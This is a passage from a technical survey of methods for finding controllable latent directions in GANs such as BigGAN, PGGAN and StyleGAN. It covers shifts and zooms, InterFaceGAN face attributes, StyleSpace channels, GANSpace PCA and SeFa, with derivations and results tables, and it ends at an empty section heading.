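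Knowing g allows a different kind of edit. Jahanian and colleagues move an object by a given amount from wherever it happens to be. With g and u, a user can instead ask for a particular position, by finding the s that corresponds to it and using the code

z − ⟨z, u⟩u + su

This replaces the code's old projection with s. The same method can give a set of images any chosen spread of positions or sizes.

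For BigGAN, Plumerault and colleagues chose ten ImageNet categories of objects and avoided scenes such as beaches and cliffs. They used a separate direction for each category and measured the object's horizontal position, vertical position and size with a saliency model. The measurements followed the requested values fairly closely, though the paper presents them only as curves and gives no overall error. At the largest scales, the measured size stopped following the requested size. Plumerault and colleagues attribute this to the saliency model, which performs poorly when an object fills the frame. That is plausible, but the curves don't rule out that the direction itself failed.

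They then pooled the data from all the categories and fitted one shared direction for each property. These directions also controlled position and size, but it is unclear which categories they were tested on. The results caption refers to ten other categories that were not used in training, while the main text seems to describe the original ten. If the caption is right, the directions carried over to new kinds of object. Otherwise, the test shows only that ten categories can share a direction fitted to all of them.

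Another group, Patel, Kumari and colleagues (2020), applied the method in *LT-GAN* to two BigGANs, one with standard training and one with an extra training task meant to make latent moves more consistent. They found directions for brightness, scale and both kinds of shift in each model, and judged the edits smoother in the second. Their evidence is example pictures, which show that the method works on other copies of BigGAN but not how precisely.

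### Calculating the vector from the first layer

Plumerault and colleagues also checked which parts of BigGAN's code their directions used. The directions mostly used the first part, which feeds the 4×4 grid at the start of the network. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues build their method on this first layer. Moving the grid's contents one cell to the right should move the final picture by about a quarter of its width, so they can calculate the direction for that shift from the layer's weights, without generating any images.

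Write the output of the first layer as Wz + b, where W is the matrix of weights and b the list of biases. In the 128×128 BigGAN, z here means only the first chunk of 20 numbers, and the output has 4 × 4 × 1,536 values. Let P be the matrix that performs the edit on the grid. For a shift, P moves everything by one cell. For a zoom-in, it enlarges the grid twofold by repeating cells, and for a zoom-out it keeps every second cell. The aim is to find a vector q that changes the grid in the same way as P, on average over random codes:

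minimise over q: E‖D(W(z + q) + b − P(Wz + b))‖²

D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that has the same effect as the mask. For example, after a shift to the right, the image's leftmost column has no target, so D multiplies it by zero.

The average of z is zero, and the expression therefore splits into two parts:

E‖D(I − P)Wz‖² + ‖D(Wq + (I − P)b)‖²

Only the second part contains q. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution

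q = (WᵀD²W)⁻¹ WᵀD²(P − I)b

For example, suppose the grid is a single row of four cells and the code is a single number. The biases are b = (0, 1, 0, 0), so the average image has some feature in the second cell. Raising the code by 1 lowers the second cell by 0.5 and raises the third by 0.5, so W = (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0). To move the feature one cell to the right, the formula gives q = 1/0.5 = 2. Adding 2 to the code changes the average grid to (0, 0, 1, 0).

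The example also shows a limitation of the formula: it uses b, the grid for the average code, so it does not depend on the individual image. The first part of the split expression is the error left by each image's difference from the average, and no fixed vector can reduce it. This supports the doubt about the earlier proof, because even in the first layer, one vector for all images is the best fit on average but not exact for each image.

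The method also depends on the later layers carrying a change in the grid through to the picture. Results for BigGAN and a simpler DCGAN-type network support this, but other networks may behave differently. *EQ-VAE* (2025) reports that in standard autoencoders, which compress an image into a small grid and then rebuild it, the grid for an enlarged picture is not simply an enlarged version of the original grid. Extra training to make the two agree improved the images rebuilt from transformed grids. The formula doesn't apply to StyleGAN as it stands, because every image starts from the same grid and the code enters only afterwards.

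### Paths that come to an end

Adding q again and again eventually produces a code that the generator hardly ever received in training, and the image falls apart. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues therefore also calculated paths that stop by themselves. In one of them, each step first shrinks the code and then adds q:

zₙ₊₁ = Mzₙ + q

M is a diagonal matrix, which also comes directly from the first layer's weights. Each diagonal entry is

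Mᵢᵢ = wᵢᵀD²Pwᵢ / wᵢᵀD²wᵢ

where wᵢ is column i of W. In practice these entries were smaller than 1 in size, so the steps get shorter and the path approaches the end-point

(I − M)⁻¹q

For a single number with M = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the end-point is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A path starting at 0 rises towards it through 0.5, 0.9 and 1.22, and a path starting at 4 comes down to it. Every image therefore ends with the same first chunk, but the images still differ because the path leaves the other five chunks of BigGAN's code unchanged.

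Another path keeps the code's length constant and follows a great circle, the shortest route around a sphere, until the code points along the chosen direction. If v is the unit vector in that direction, the path ends at ‖z₀‖v. The image stays natural, but the code gradually loses its components in every other direction, so other properties change too. In one example, a dog moved to the centre of the frame as it grew.

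To prevent such changes, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues used a smaller circle, along which only two components of the code change. Both came from the singular value decomposition of W, which ranks directions by how strongly they alter the first layer's output. One was a direction whose visible effect was zoom, and the other was the weakest direction, which could offset the change in length with little visible effect. For Labradors, this path moved the dog sideways by an average of 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for three other walks. It also enlarged the dog less, to an average area of 0.76, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the others.

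The pixel edit would produce a nonzero shift, though. If software enlarges the centre of a picture, a dog to the right of the centre moves further right. The small circle instead enlarges the dog where it stands. Both are reasonable meanings of "zoom", so anyone testing a zoom axis should state which one they expect.

### Cost, precision and side effects

| | Jahanian and colleagues | Plumerault and colleagues | Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues |
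|---|---|---|---|
| What the edit changes | The generated image | The generated image | The 4×4 grid after the first layer |
| Search | Gradient descent on w through the whole generator | A search for each edited image's code, then a fit | One formula |
| Control of the amount | Step in units of the edit, often with too little effect | A fitted curve from projection to position or size | Step chosen by the user, or a calculated end-point |
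| Side effects | Changes of lighting in PGGAN | Changes of background with vertical position | Movement towards the centre during zoom, except on the small circle |

The formula takes by far the least computation of the three methods. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues report that training one direction by the method of Jahanian and colleagues took 40 minutes on BigGAN-deep at 512×512, while their own singular value decomposition took 327 milliseconds and gave all its directions at once. That time is not for the zoom formula, but the formula should also be quick, since for the 128×128 BigGAN it only has to invert a 20×20 matrix. There is no comparable time for the method of Plumerault and colleagues, but the example run in their published code uses 50 trajectories for one property of one class, and each trajectory needs a series of searches through the generator.

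Saving time this way seems to reduce quality only slightly. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues generated 30,000 images from each of 100 classes and used an object detector to compare their straight walks with those of Jahanian and colleagues. The sizes and positions of the objects had similar distributions after two steps and after five. The curved walks differed more, and those of Jahanian and colleagues often changed the brightness as well. After five steps, the new curved walks gave more realistic images but slightly weaker zooms and shifts.

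Härkönen and colleagues add some outside support by comparing BigGAN zoom and shift directions from their own search, which uses no targets, with those of Jahanian and colleagues. Their comparison also included face attributes in StyleGAN. Some edits looked very similar, and in some both methods changed several things at once. Because they picked their own directions by hand to match, the resemblance shows that a search without targets can find a similar zoom, but not that it always will.

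Plumerault and colleagues argue that their method gives the most precise control because g accounts for steps with unequal effects. The argument is sound where the relation is curved, as in dSprites, but they did not compare their method with that of Jahanian and colleagues on the same images. Plumerault's method is the natural choice for putting an object at a particular place, but the formula is enough for someone who only wants a zoom slider on BigGAN.

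Some side effects come from the edit itself. Software that shifts an image vertically moves the horizon along with the object, so a "vertical position" axis may change the scenery too. Plumerault and colleagues found that their direction for vertical position relied more on the fifth part of BigGAN's code than their other two directions did, and they suspect the moving background is why. Jahanian and colleagues found that objects in StyleGAN images didn't keep their exact shape during zooms and shifts.

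### Edits that software cannot make

All three methods can find only changes that someone can program on pixels, which excludes smiles, for example. The formula for the first layer is even narrower because it covers only geometric changes that make sense on a 4×4 grid.

To recolour only the car in a picture, Jahanian and colleagues first marked out its pixels, and StyleGAN learned to restrict the change roughly to that area. For rotation in depth, they tilted the whole image like a flat board, which is a poor model of a turning head because a flat picture doesn't show the far side. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues transferred pose by copying the first chunk of one BigGAN code into another, even between classes. This doesn't require a program for the edit, but it does require an image that already has the right pose.

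Image-editing models that follow written instructions have since made many more targets available. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used such edits to find directions in three models that generate both text and images. For each property, they made 100 pairs of pictures by editing an image in opposite ways, for example to make a person happier and sadder. They averaged the differences between the model's internal values for the two pictures in each pair, then added the resulting vector while the model generated new images. This worked for properties that a pixel program could not edit, such as emotion and cleanliness.

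How accurately such a direction is named depends on how well the editing model followed its instructions. Zeng and colleagues checked every pair by eye and replaced the failed edits, which made up fewer than 5%. Edits of size, depth and left–right position were less reliable and required other editing models. Left–right position also gave the weakest results, with moderate success in only one of the three generators, although it is among the easiest edits to program on pixels. A plausible reason is that Zeng and colleagues averaged the internal values over the whole picture, which may have removed much of the information about the object's position.

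## Finding pose and face-attribute axes from labels

When image software can't edit an attribute, a classifier can pick out generated faces that already have it. Shen and colleagues used such a classifier in their InterFaceGAN method to find directions for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses in PGGAN. The method compares the latent codes of faces that score high on an attribute with those of faces that score low.

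### From scored faces to a vector

The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. It scores smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, and locates five landmarks on the face. Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored them with the classifier. They needed this many partly because PGGAN rarely produces faces with eyeglasses.

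For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They left out the other 96% because the classifier is unreliable on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones when the attribute is age. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 70% of the kept faces, giving it each face's 512-number code and a high or low label, but not the image. The SVM finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, with the widest possible gap between them. The direction n is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, so moving along n is the shortest way across it.

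The labels can also come from people. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, trained an SVM on them in the same way, and got a "quality" direction. Moving along it repaired some of the defects.

### Turning a head with a left-or-right label

CelebA's standard labels don't include yaw, the angle of a head's turn to the left or right, so Shen and colleagues computed it from the five landmarks. This works because the tip of the nose moves sideways relative to the eyes as the head turns. If the eyes are at horizontal pixel positions 80 and 144, a nose at 112 is midway between them, which suggests that the person is facing the camera. A nose at 128 is off-centre by a quarter of the distance between the eyes, which suggests a turn.

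The SVM is trained only on the labels "left" and "right", yet moving a code z along the direction n it finds turns the head gradually. If yaw grows roughly in proportion to nᵀz, the code's position along n, then every boundary between smaller and larger angles is perpendicular to n, whether it separates far left from far right or 10 degrees from 20. The generator is also continuous, so small steps along n give small changes in the image.

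Shen and colleagues found that the direction could produce profile views even though the training photographs contained few of them. *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023) found that over 40% of the faces in CelebA had a yaw within 10 degrees of frontal, and only 4.48% were beyond 40 degrees. *Hijack-GAN* (2020) used a pose-estimation network to control yaw and pitch (nodding) in generators trained on CelebA-HQ, but roll (tilting towards one shoulder) was almost impossible to control because the photographs are aligned by the eyes.

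### How well the boundaries sort faces

Shen and colleagues tested each PGGAN boundary on the 6,000 clear cases held back from training and on 480,000 random faces. The table gives the percentage of codes on the correct side.

| | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| All faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

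The clear cases are easy to sort because they come from the two extremes of the scores. Most random faces are less extreme, so a small error in the boundary or the classifier can put them on the wrong side. Age has the largest drop, 22.6 points, which makes sense because so many faces fall between young and old. Pose drops by only 9.7 points, perhaps because landmarks measure it more directly. Some of the drop could also come from attributes that depend on the code nonlinearly, which a flat boundary can't capture. The percentages aren't enough to separate these explanations.

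The 80.1% accuracy for eyeglasses is harder to interpret, because always predicting "no eyeglasses" would score higher if fewer than 19.9% of PGGAN's faces wear them.

These percentages don't measure how well the edits work. A boundary can classify ambiguous faces poorly and still provide a good editing direction, because a useful edit only has to change a face in the intended way.

### Angles between the directions

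The linear model behind the method predicts how the directions should relate to one another. Let the scores for two attributes be

s₁ = λ₁n₁ᵀz and s₂ = λ₂n₂ᵀz

Because z is standard Gaussian, the two scores have covariance λ₁λ₂n₁ᵀn₂ and variances λ₁² and λ₂². Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives n₁ᵀn₂, so the correlation between the scores across random faces should equal the cosine of the angle between the directions.

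Shen and colleagues calculated both for PGGAN, and they agree fairly well:

| Pair | Cosine of directions | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and age | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The agreement supports the linear model, although both columns depend on the same classifier.

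The cosines between pose and the other four attributes all lie between −0.06 and −0.04. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so pose is about as unrelated to the other attributes as a random vector. The cosine of 0.52 between eyeglasses and gender is about twelve times that size, so adding eyeglasses by moving along the original direction should also make the face more masculine.

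### Removing one attribute from another

Shen and colleagues correct for this overlap by subtracting it, an operation they call conditional manipulation. To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, they use the direction

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

For example, let gender be n₂ = (1, 0), with male as the positive side. An eyeglasses direction of length one with a cosine of 0.52 to gender is n₁ = (0.52, 0.854). A step of 3 along n₁ also moves the code by 3 × 0.52 = 1.56 towards male. Subtracting the overlap gives

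(0.52, 0.854) − 0.52 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.854)

This becomes (0, 1) when scaled back to length one. A step of 3 along the new direction leaves the position along the gender direction unchanged and raises the position along the eyeglasses direction by 2.56 instead of 3. With this correction, raising the eyeglasses position by the full 3 takes a step of about 3.5.

To hold age constant as well, Shen and colleagues subtract the projection onto the plane that contains both the age and gender directions. With PGGAN's cosines, that projection is 0.16 of the age direction plus 0.44 of the gender direction. Subtracting 0.38 of the age direction and 0.52 of the gender direction would remove too much, because the two directions overlap, and the edit would make people look younger and more feminine.

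In their example pictures, the corrected directions made people older without making them male, and added eyeglasses while preserving age and gender.

The correction fails in StyleGAN's W space. Shen and colleagues found an age direction there that also adds eyeglasses, even though it is almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction. Because the overlap n₁ᵀn₂ is close to zero, the correction subtracts almost nothing and the eyeglasses still appear. Shen and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN learned age and eyeglasses together as one style. In StyleGAN's Z space, the correction did separate the two.

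The distribution of the codes may be part of the reason. Codes in Z are spread equally in every direction, so the cosine between two directions matches the correlation between their attributes. Codes in W are spread unevenly, so two directions can be perpendicular while their attributes are strongly correlated.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) later gave a similar result for steering, which edits a model's internal values during generation. It proved that subtracting the component along a concept's direction is the linear method that removes the concept with the least change to those values, provided they have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations. Other data need rescaling first. The experiments used language models and diffusion models, so they don't show whether rescaling W would separate age from eyeglasses.

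### A direction for every label

An SVM returns a direction for any set of labels, even labels for something the generator can't produce. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, found this with a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms. They scored 500,000 generated images for 102 scene attributes, then trained an SVM for each attribute on the latent codes of the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring images. The least accurate SVM, for "railroad", still classified 72.3% of the codes correctly.

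The classifier has to give every bedroom a railroad score, perhaps based on long parallel lines. The SVM then finds a direction that separates the high-scoring bedrooms from the rest, but the label "railroad" is meaningless for that direction. Nearly all the attributes had similar accuracies, so accuracy didn't help identify the bad ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether moving along a direction raises the score. For attribute i, with classifier score Fᵢ and direction nᵢ, they calculated

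Δsᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ max(Fᵢ(G(zₖ + λnᵢ)) − Fᵢ(G(zₖ)), 0)

This averages the increase over K = 1,000 new codes for a fixed step of λ = 2. The same classifier provides the labels and the test, so its mistakes can affect both.

The formula for Δs counts every decrease as zero. If a direction raised the score by 0.2 in half the images and lowered it by 0.2 in the other half, the average change would be zero, but Δs would be 0.1. Δs is therefore better for ranking attributes than for deciding whether any one direction works.

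The ranking removed several misleading candidates. "No horizon", "man-made" and "enclosed area" were the most common attributes in the bedroom images, but they are true of almost every bedroom, so there is nothing to edit. "Wood", "indoor lighting" and "cluttered space" ranked high instead. "Cluttered space" is less common, but it can be changed. In models trained on other scenes, the test picked out "sunny" for outdoor places and "boating" for bridges.

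### Which layers respond

Yang and colleagues also applied the test to separate groups of layers, using a StyleGAN trained on a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. For room layout, their score was the horizontal position of the line where two walls meet. The 14 layers divided as follows:

| Layers | What they mainly control | Users who chose these layers |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 | Layout and viewpoint | 95% |
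| Next 4 | Objects that distinguish one type of room from another | 90% |
| Next 6 | Attributes such as lighting and materials | 85% |
| Last 2 | Colour scheme | 75% |

The percentages come from 20 people who looked at edited images and chose the most suitable layers for each kind of change.

Yang and colleagues found that applying the "indoor lighting" direction to all layers also changed objects in the room. When they applied it only to the attribute layers, it brightened the room without changing the objects. In the first two layers, the directions for layout, room type, lighting and colour all changed only the layout. A direction's name is therefore reliable only for the layers where someone has checked it.

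Editing the object layers could turn a living room into a bedroom, replacing the sofa with a bed and pillows while leaving a lamp in place. Changing the layout barely affected the attribute scores, but changing the indoor lighting also changed the natural lighting. Limiting an edit to certain layers therefore doesn't separate attributes that share those layers.

BigGAN gave a similar but coarser result. In a 12-layer version trained on scenes, attributes responded best in the upper six layers. PGGAN can't be divided this way, but Yang and colleagues could still use the test to rank its directions.

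### Single channels in StyleSpace

An edit in StyleGAN2 can target a single feature map instead of a whole layer, because each feature map has its own style value, or channel. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) searched these channels directly in the space S, which it calls StyleSpace. At 1024×1024, S has 9,088 dimensions, of which 6,048 control feature maps. The other 3,040 control the conversion to red, green and blue, and affect only colour.

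Wu and colleagues compared the spaces on disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three existing measures that each have a maximum of 1. They trained models to predict 31 facial attributes from the codes and examined which numbers in a code each prediction relied on. Disentanglement is high when each number relates to at most one attribute. Completeness is high when at most one number controls each attribute. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

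| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

In a separate comparison on different images, S also scored higher than W+, with 0.63 against 0.54 for disentanglement.

The first two measures reward attributes that line up with single coordinates of the code. A space would score badly if each attribute had its own direction but those directions were at an angle to the coordinate axes. The Gaussian distribution of Z does not favor alignment with its coordinates, so the low scores for Z are little evidence about the quality of the directions an SVM finds there. The scores for S do suggest that changing one channel at a time is worth trying.

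To find the right channel, Wu and colleagues used 10 to 30 example images that have the attribute, and none that lack it. For each channel they measured how far each example's value lies from the average of all generated images, in standard deviations. They then ranked the channels by

θ = |mean of these distances| / standard deviation of these distances

If a channel averages 2 standard deviations above its overall mean in grey-haired faces, with a spread of 0.5 between examples, its θ is 4. A channel with the same average but a spread of 2 has a θ of only 1, because it is unusual in some examples and ordinary in others.

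Wu and colleagues ranked channels using 1,000 examples per attribute, then inspected the top 30 by eye. For 16 of 26 attributes, they found at least one channel that cleanly controlled the attribute on its own. The top-ranked channel worked for 14 of these. Smiling and gender each had one such channel, while eyeglasses had four. In tests on smile, sideburns and grey hair, just 20 examples were enough to put a working channel in the top five more than 92% of the time, when the search covered only channels affecting the relevant part of the face.

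The remaining ten attributes had no clean channel. "Young" was one of them, although wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses each had one. An age direction may therefore combine several smaller changes that tend to occur together in the training photographs, and someone who wants to age a face without adding eyeglasses could leave that change out.

Wu and colleagues also compared edits with a measure they call attribute dependency. They adjusted the size of each edit until the classifier's raw score for the target attribute changed by a set amount, then measured how much the scores for other attributes changed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing a single channel changed the other attributes less than moving along a direction from InterFaceGAN or Härkönen and colleagues' GANSpace. The comparison includes only attributes that all three methods could find, so it leaves out those without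 a clean channel.

That search did not include head pose. *Generative Fields* (2025) controls pose in S with neural networks that extract the three head angles and 51 facial landmarks from a reference picture, then use them to adjust the styles throughout the generator. The method leaves out the 17 landmarks along the outline of the face because they depend on who the person is.

### Scores for memorability and labels from text

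The score doesn't have to describe a visible feature. *GANalyze*, by Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), made generated images more memorable. Wu and colleagues list it with InterFaceGAN among the methods that need a pretrained classifier. With a property like memorability, the edited images also show what the classifier responds to, which may not be what people remember.

CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, can label generated faces from the name of an attribute alone, replacing a classifier trained on labelled photographs. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan et al., 2025) measured how much accuracy is lost with this replacement in a StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ.

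The method inserts a small network into a trained generator and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. An encoder turns the generator's internal values into scores for named concepts, plus 40 unnamed numbers for everything else. A decoder turns these back into internal values, and the generator finishes the image. Each yes-or-no concept has two scores, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", and a user edits the image by swapping them, without having to choose a step size.

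Kulkarni and colleagues also tried searching, without the decoder, for a small change to the internal values that makes the encoder predict the desired concept. This search runs separately for each image, so it doesn't produce one direction that works for all faces, but it usually succeeded more often.

Success here means that an image without the target concept has it after the edit, according to a separate classifier. The table shows the results for different sources of labels, all with the full encoder and decoder in training:

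| Source of labels | Accuracy of concept scores | Success by swapping | Success by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 67.3% | 20.6% | 29.2% |
| Text and 128 labelled photographs | 76.1% | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| Trained classifiers | 86.0% | 40.3% | 61.7% |

Using text labels roughly halved the success rate. The comparison somewhat favours the trained classifiers, because the classifier used to evaluate the results was also trained on the dataset's labels. The concepts also include "attractive" and "heavy makeup", for which CLIP's labels could reasonably differ from the human ones.

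A simpler version trains only the encoder and edits by searching. With labels from trained classifiers, it succeeded on average 68.0% of the time on StyleGAN2 and 47.3% on PGGAN, but success varied widely between concepts. When human viewers checked this version's edits on StyleGAN2, they recognised a smile in 77.4% of attempts but a female face in only 19.9%.

Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their success rate doesn't measure unwanted changes outside the named concepts. An edit that adds a smile and also changes the person's hair colour still counts as a success.

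## Finding axes from principal components and from the weights

Some methods find axes without starting from a chosen property. They rank directions by how much change they produce, and a person then looks at the top ones and names them. Härkönen and colleagues did this in GANSpace by sampling codes and measuring how they vary. In *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, Shen and Zhou (2020) introduced SeFa ("semantic factorization"), which calculates directions from the generator's weights without generating any images. Both methods assume that the directions with the largest effects are the ones people can name.

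### Principal components in StyleGAN and BigGAN

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on. Each direction is a component, and a point's position along it is a coordinate.

PCA is useful only where codes vary more in some directions than in others, as they do in StyleGAN's W space but not in Z. Härkönen and colleagues therefore drew a million random codes z, passed them through the mapping network, and applied PCA to the resulting codes w. The edit is

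w′ = w + Vx

The columns of V are the components, numbered from 0 and ordered from the most variation to the least. The list x has one slider value per component, which stays at zero until the user moves that slider. According to Härkönen and colleagues, the computation took about 2 minutes on a fairly powerful desktop computer.

BigGAN has no W, so they applied PCA to the output of BigGAN-deep's first linear layer, the first place where the variation is unequal. Let yⱼ be that layer's output for the code zⱼ, μ the average output, and vₖ component k. The coordinate of sample j is then

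xₖⱼ = vₖᵀ(yⱼ − μ)

These components are directions in the layer's output, but a user can change only z. To carry component k back to the latent space, Härkönen and colleagues used linear regression on a new set of random codes:

uₖ = argmin over u: Σⱼ ‖u xₖⱼ − zⱼ‖²

For a single component, the solution is Σⱼ xₖⱼzⱼ / Σⱼ xₖⱼ². This weighted sum adds codes with positive coordinates and subtracts codes with negative ones. It is much like subtracting the average code of faces looking left from that of faces looking right, except that the weights come from coordinates instead of labels. The edited code is z + Ux, where the columns of U are the directions uₖ.

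Härkönen and colleagues reported 1.5 hours of computation for BigGAN-deep at 512×512. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues measured 14 hours for the same model and found that the regression took the most time.

### Editing only some layers

The largest components often mix several properties. In StyleGAN2's face generator, component 0 mainly changes gender, component 1 turns the head and changes gender, and component 2 changes rotation, age, gender and background.

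Limiting a component to some layers can separate these effects. Härkönen and colleagues write E(v1, 0-2) for an edit that adds component 1 only to the copies of w that enter layers 0 to 2. This edit still turned the head, but it changed gender and identity less than applying component 1 to all layers did. Component 4 changed lighting, age and hairstyle, but it mostly changed lighting when applied only from layer 5 onwards. Component 10 controlled hair colour when limited to layers 7 and 8.

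BigGAN-deep needs separate copies of z for such edits, and Härkönen and colleagues supplied them without retraining the network:

yᵢ = Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁, zᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the output of layer i and zᵢ is the copy of the code that enters it. StyleGAN was trained with mixed codes, but BigGAN was not, so giving its layers different codes could have ruined the image. Härkönen and colleagues tested this by replacing the code with another one from layer 1, 4 or 8 onwards. Replacing it early changed the whole image, while replacing it later made smaller and more local changes. From layer 8 onwards, the same new code had similar effects on colour and texture in images of a dog and a church.

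This made layer-wise edits possible in BigGAN-deep. For example, component 54 added clouds when applied to layers 6 to 14, and component 64 added grass when applied to layers 6 to 9. Härkönen and colleagues had the impression that BigGAN's layer inputs were more entangled than StyleGAN's, but they did not measure it.

### What the components control

In every generator that Härkönen and colleagues explored, large changes of layout and viewpoint appeared only in the first 20 components. Later components changed the appearance of objects, the background and details. Some of these still altered shapes. For example, component 31 changed the shape of a bed, and component 37 changed the roundness of a face.

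In StyleGAN2's face generator, the first 100 of the 512 principal components account for 85% of the variance in w. Faces rebuilt from only those 100 keep nearly all their overall details. *DragGANSpace* (2025) takes advantage of this by applying PCA to StyleGAN's W+ space, so that an image-editing program has fewer numbers to optimise.

In BigGAN-deep, component 0 moves the object and component 6 zooms. Both were derived from huskies alone, but Härkönen and colleagues found that they also worked on lighthouses, castles and barns. Later components were less reliable, and their effects could change from class to class, as with the "bluer" direction.

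Some entanglements remained even after Härkönen and colleagues limited edits to certain layers. Making a car more "sporty" put it on an open road, while a more "family" car appeared in woods or on city streets. They suggest that these backgrounds come from marketing photographs. Turning a dog often opened its mouth, and one end of a gender direction seemed to place the person in front of a microphone. PCA alone can't separate such pairs, because it measures how much the codes vary and not which properties belong together.

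They also compared the first eight components with eight random directions in a StyleGAN2 trained on cats:

| | First eight components | Eight random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fix these eight, randomise the other 504 | Pose and camera stay roughly the same, appearance changes | Almost everything changes |
| Randomise these eight, fix the other 504 | Pose and camera change, appearance stays roughly the same | Almost nothing changes |

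The results for random directions are unsurprising, because eight random perpendicular directions out of 512 carry on average only 8/512, or 1.6%, of the variance, so randomising them should change little. A fairer comparison would use enough random directions to change the images as much as the first eight components do.

The separation of pose from appearance is more informative, because the amount of variation doesn't explain why the first eight components don't change the colours. This separation was weaker in StyleGAN's aligned faces, where the first ten components also changed the person's identity. The evidence is example pictures from a few generators, without measurements of pose or appearance.

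### Calculating directions from the weights

SeFa starts from the first step that a generator applies to a code, which is a linear formula:

y = Az + b

A is a matrix of weights and b a list of biases. After a move of α along a direction n, the output becomes

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The added term, αAn, doesn't contain z, so at this step the edit is the same for every image. If An is zero, the edit has no effect at all. Shen and Zhou therefore look for the direction of length one that makes An as long as possible:

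maximise ‖An‖² subject to nᵀn = 1

The squared length ‖An‖² equals nᵀAᵀAn. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ gives

nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1)

The derivative with respect to n is 2AᵀAn − 2λn. Setting it to zero leaves

AᵀAn = λn

Every solution is therefore an eigenvector of AᵀA, a vector that the matrix scales without changing its direction. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ gives ‖An‖² = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. SeFa's next directions are the eigenvectors with the next-largest eigenvalues, and all of the directions are perpendicular to one another.

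For example, suppose the code has two numbers and the first step has two outputs, 2z₁ + 2z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The rows of A are (2, 2) and (1, −1), and the rows of AᵀA are (5, 3) and (3, 5). The eigenvalues solve

(5 − λ)² − 9 = 0

which gives 8 and 2. For λ = 8, the equation 5n₁ + 3n₂ = 8n₁ requires n₁ = n₂, so the first direction is (0.71, 0.71). A step of 1 along it raises the first output by √8, or 2.83, and leaves the second unchanged. The other direction, (0.71, −0.71), raises only the second output, by 1.41. Changing z₁ alone by 1 would change both outputs.

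GANSpace's regression finds the same first direction. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the two outputs are uncorrelated and have variances of 8 and 2, so the first component is the first output. Regressing the latent code on it gives (2, 2)/8 = (0.25, 0.25), the same direction as (0.71, 0.71). With enough samples, GANSpace and SeFa agree for any linear first layer with Gaussian codes and distinct eigenvalues. In *OptGAN*, Zhang and Schomaker (2022) also argue that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights and that GANSpace gives almost the same result with enough data.

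The agreement between GANSpace and SeFa may not hold in StyleGAN's W. GANSpace ranks directions by how much the codes vary along them, whereas SeFa ranks them by how much a step of fixed length changes the styles. A direction in which w hardly varies can still have a strong effect on the styles, so SeFa could rank it near the top and GANSpace near the bottom.

### What "first layer" means in each generator

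In PGGAN, A is the matrix that turns the code into the initial 4×4 feature maps. In StyleGAN, each layer has its own A, which turns w into that layer's style, and a researcher can stack the matrices of all layers, or of a chosen group, into one larger A. BigGAN has both kinds of matrix. Shen and Zhou analysed only the part of BigGAN's input that comes from z and left out the class embedding.

The directions SeFa finds depend on which layers it is applied to. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) applied it to layers 0–1, 2–5, 6–13 and all layers of StyleGAN2, and found the most varied and meaningful directions in layers 6–13. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues decomposed each of BigGAN's inputs separately. They used singular vectors, which are the same as SeFa's eigenvectors for a given matrix.

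Unlike the derivation, a copy of SeFa's code hosted by Hugging Face scales each output's weights to length one before it computes the eigenvectors. This copy covers PGGAN and StyleGAN but not BigGAN. In the example above, the scaling turns the rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) into (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). AᵀA then becomes the identity matrix, and both eigenvalues equal 1, so SeFa can't rank one direction above another. In a real generator with thousands of outputs, the scaling favours directions that affect many outputs over directions that strongly affect a few. The code therefore doesn't simply rank directions by the length of An.

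### Large changes and nameable changes

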